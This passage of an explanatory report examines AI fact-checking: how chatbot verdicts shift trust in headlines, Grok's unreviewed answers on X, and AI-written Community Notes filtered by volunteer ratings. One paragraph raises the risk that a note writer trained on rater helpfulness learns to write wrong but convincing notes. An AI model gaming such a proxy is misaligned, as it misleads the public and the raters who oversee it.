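| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

People followed the chatbot's verdicts whether they were right or wrong. When it called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it would have risen had the chatbot called it true. These effects may be exaggerated, because people who rate a headline before and after talking to a chatbot can guess that the researchers expect a change.

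These averages suggest that a platform should show "true" verdicts as well as "false" ones. In the feed with 5% false claims, the checker's "false" labels would remove about 35 points of trust from false claims (45 × 0.78) and 91 from true ones (95 × 0.96), so showing only those labels would do more harm than good by this measure. The checker's 855 correct "true" verdicts could add as many as 795 points of trust in true claims. The real gain would be much smaller, since people already trust many true posts and would not read hundreds of confirmations, but even an eighth of those 795 points would outweigh the loss.

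Political leanings had little influence on these results, although He, Horne and Nevo had given one chatbot left-leaning sources and instructions and the other right-leaning ones. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) found a stronger political effect in an experiment with real products and 1,592 people in the US. The AI fact-checks improved beliefs about as much as professional ones had in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from the AI search engine Perplexity.

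People seem to trust AI checkers about as much as human ones. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which 291 people saw six headlines in simulated posts, some labelled as checked by AI and others as checked by humans. Overall trust was about equal because participants thought AI was objective but lacked human judgement, and these two views cancelled out. They trusted AI more to spot suspicious wording and humans more to piece together evidence. They also preferred some explanation to none. The study did not test whether the checkers deserved this trust, and equal trust is a problem wherever AI checkers make more mistakes than human ones.

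Regular use of a fact-checking chatbot may also weaken people's own judgement. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people discussed real and fake news items with a chatbot over a month. They were 21% more accurate with the chatbot's help, but by week four their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. The evidence is tentative because the study was small and each person judged only four new items per session. The 21% gain is also a best case, because the researchers had removed the six of 55 items that the chatbot misjudged.

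### Grok answers without review

On X, users can tag Grok under a post to request a fact-check, and it replies publicly, usually within seconds, without anyone reviewing the answer. Renault and colleagues counted 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. An error rate of 10% would mean about 167,000 wrong answers.

The true rate may well have been higher. On posts that both systems rated, they agreed only 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false, so at least one of them was wrong. Professional fact-checkers often disagree too, but on a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that each system agreed with the professionals less often than the professionals agreed with each other. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly did better than the one that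 replies on X.

Readers often cannot check the answer either. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers in early 2026 named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

Grok relies partly on professional fact-checkers. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), it sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material during the 2026 war in the Middle East. In other cases it answered correctly and cited fact-checking organisations such as Factnameh.

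### AI-written notes with volunteer review

In X's Community Notes programme, people review AI-written corrections before the public sees them. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and since September 2025 approved AI programs have written them too. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest AI writer, which their own team at SpaceXAI runs. It combines choosing claims, abstaining and human review. Over 28 days in June 2026, its largest source of posts went through these steps:

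1. X supplied 682,889 posts that users had questioned, for example by asking Grok whether they were true.
2. A model estimated which posts were likely to end up with a helpful note and kept 116,649.
3. Language models researched these and drafted notes for 76,787, declining the rest because the post needed no correction or the sources were too weak.
4. Automatic filters checked the drafts, and the system submitted notes on 8,981 posts.
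5. Volunteers' ratings led X to display notes on 946.

Only about one post in 720 received a displayed note from this writer. Across all its sources, however, it produced 52% of the notes displayed on X that month. Of all posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human-written proposal. Some of these might have attracted one if an AI note had not been proposed first, but AI writers have probably increased the number of posts that get notes.

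It is less clear whether AI notes are better than human ones. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. But people can write about any post, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged. Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, and found that X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

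That comparison is biased against the AI notes, because they usually came later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score (0.21 against 0.18). Raters of all political leanings also tended to prefer them.

The most common distinctive complaint about the AI notes was that they weren't needed. On average, 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes carried this tag, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Often the reason was that the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. This happened even though the system could decline to write a note, and did so for 36% of posts. Raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often.

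Experts did not check the accuracy of the AI notes in any of these studies. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it predates the AI writers. Helpfulness ratings are an imperfect substitute for accuracy checks, particularly because Miller's team trained its writer on what raters had previously found helpful, so it could learn to write wrong notes that sound convincing. Requiring agreement across political lines protects against partisan notes, but much less against mistakes that neither side notices.

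The AI notes also come from very few contributors. The publication Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. A systematic weakness in one of them can affect thousands of notes.

Review also takes time. In R Street's data, notes that received a final rating took a median of about six hours to get one, whether a person or an AI wrote them. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement, and that 91% of posts with a proposed note never display one. According to a study that Miller and colleagues cite, a displayed note reduces later reposts by 46%. If reposts follow the same pattern as other engagement, a note that appears after 80% of them prevents about 9% of the total (0.46 × 20%). A note that appeared after 40% would prevent about 28%.

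Fact-checking organisations can avoid this trade-off by using AI only to find claims, as Full Fact does with health videos. A wrong suggestion then wastes some of the staff's reading time, but the public never sees it.

### When an imperfect check is better than none

The best argument for automated verdicts is that most doubtful posts otherwise get no check. Wack and Warren found that 84.4% of the posts users asked Grok about had no community note at all, and only 3.3% had one that was displayed. Notes also cannot help people who doubt a true post, because X does not display notes confirming that a post is accurate, although volunteers had written 2,981 of them on the posts in the study.

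Whether the verdicts do more good than harm depends on what people would believe without them. In the feed with 5% false claims, someone who believed everything would be wrong about 50 claims in 1,000. Someone who always followed the 90% accurate checker would be wrong about 100, believing 5 false claims and rejecting 95 true ones. The checker prevents 45 false beliefs but creates 95 mistaken doubts, so following it is worthwhile only if believing a false claim is more than about twice as harmful as doubting a true one. That may be the case for a fake cancer cure, but probably not for most political gossip.

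The case for automated verdicts is much stronger for claims that people ask about. With the mix of posts sent to Grok, the same checker would prevent 437 false beliefs per 1,000 claims and cause 51 mistaken doubts. A platform therefore has good reason to answer users' questions automatically, with sources, but not to label posts "false" automatically across the whole feed.

This reasoning assumes that the alternative is no check at all. Meta has ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and introduced its own version of Community Notes. If automated checks replace professional ones, they have to do better than the human fact-checks that raised discernment by 18 points in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. The automated checks would also lose some of their best evidence, since R Street found that AI notes often cite Snopes, PolitiFact and AFP Fact Check.
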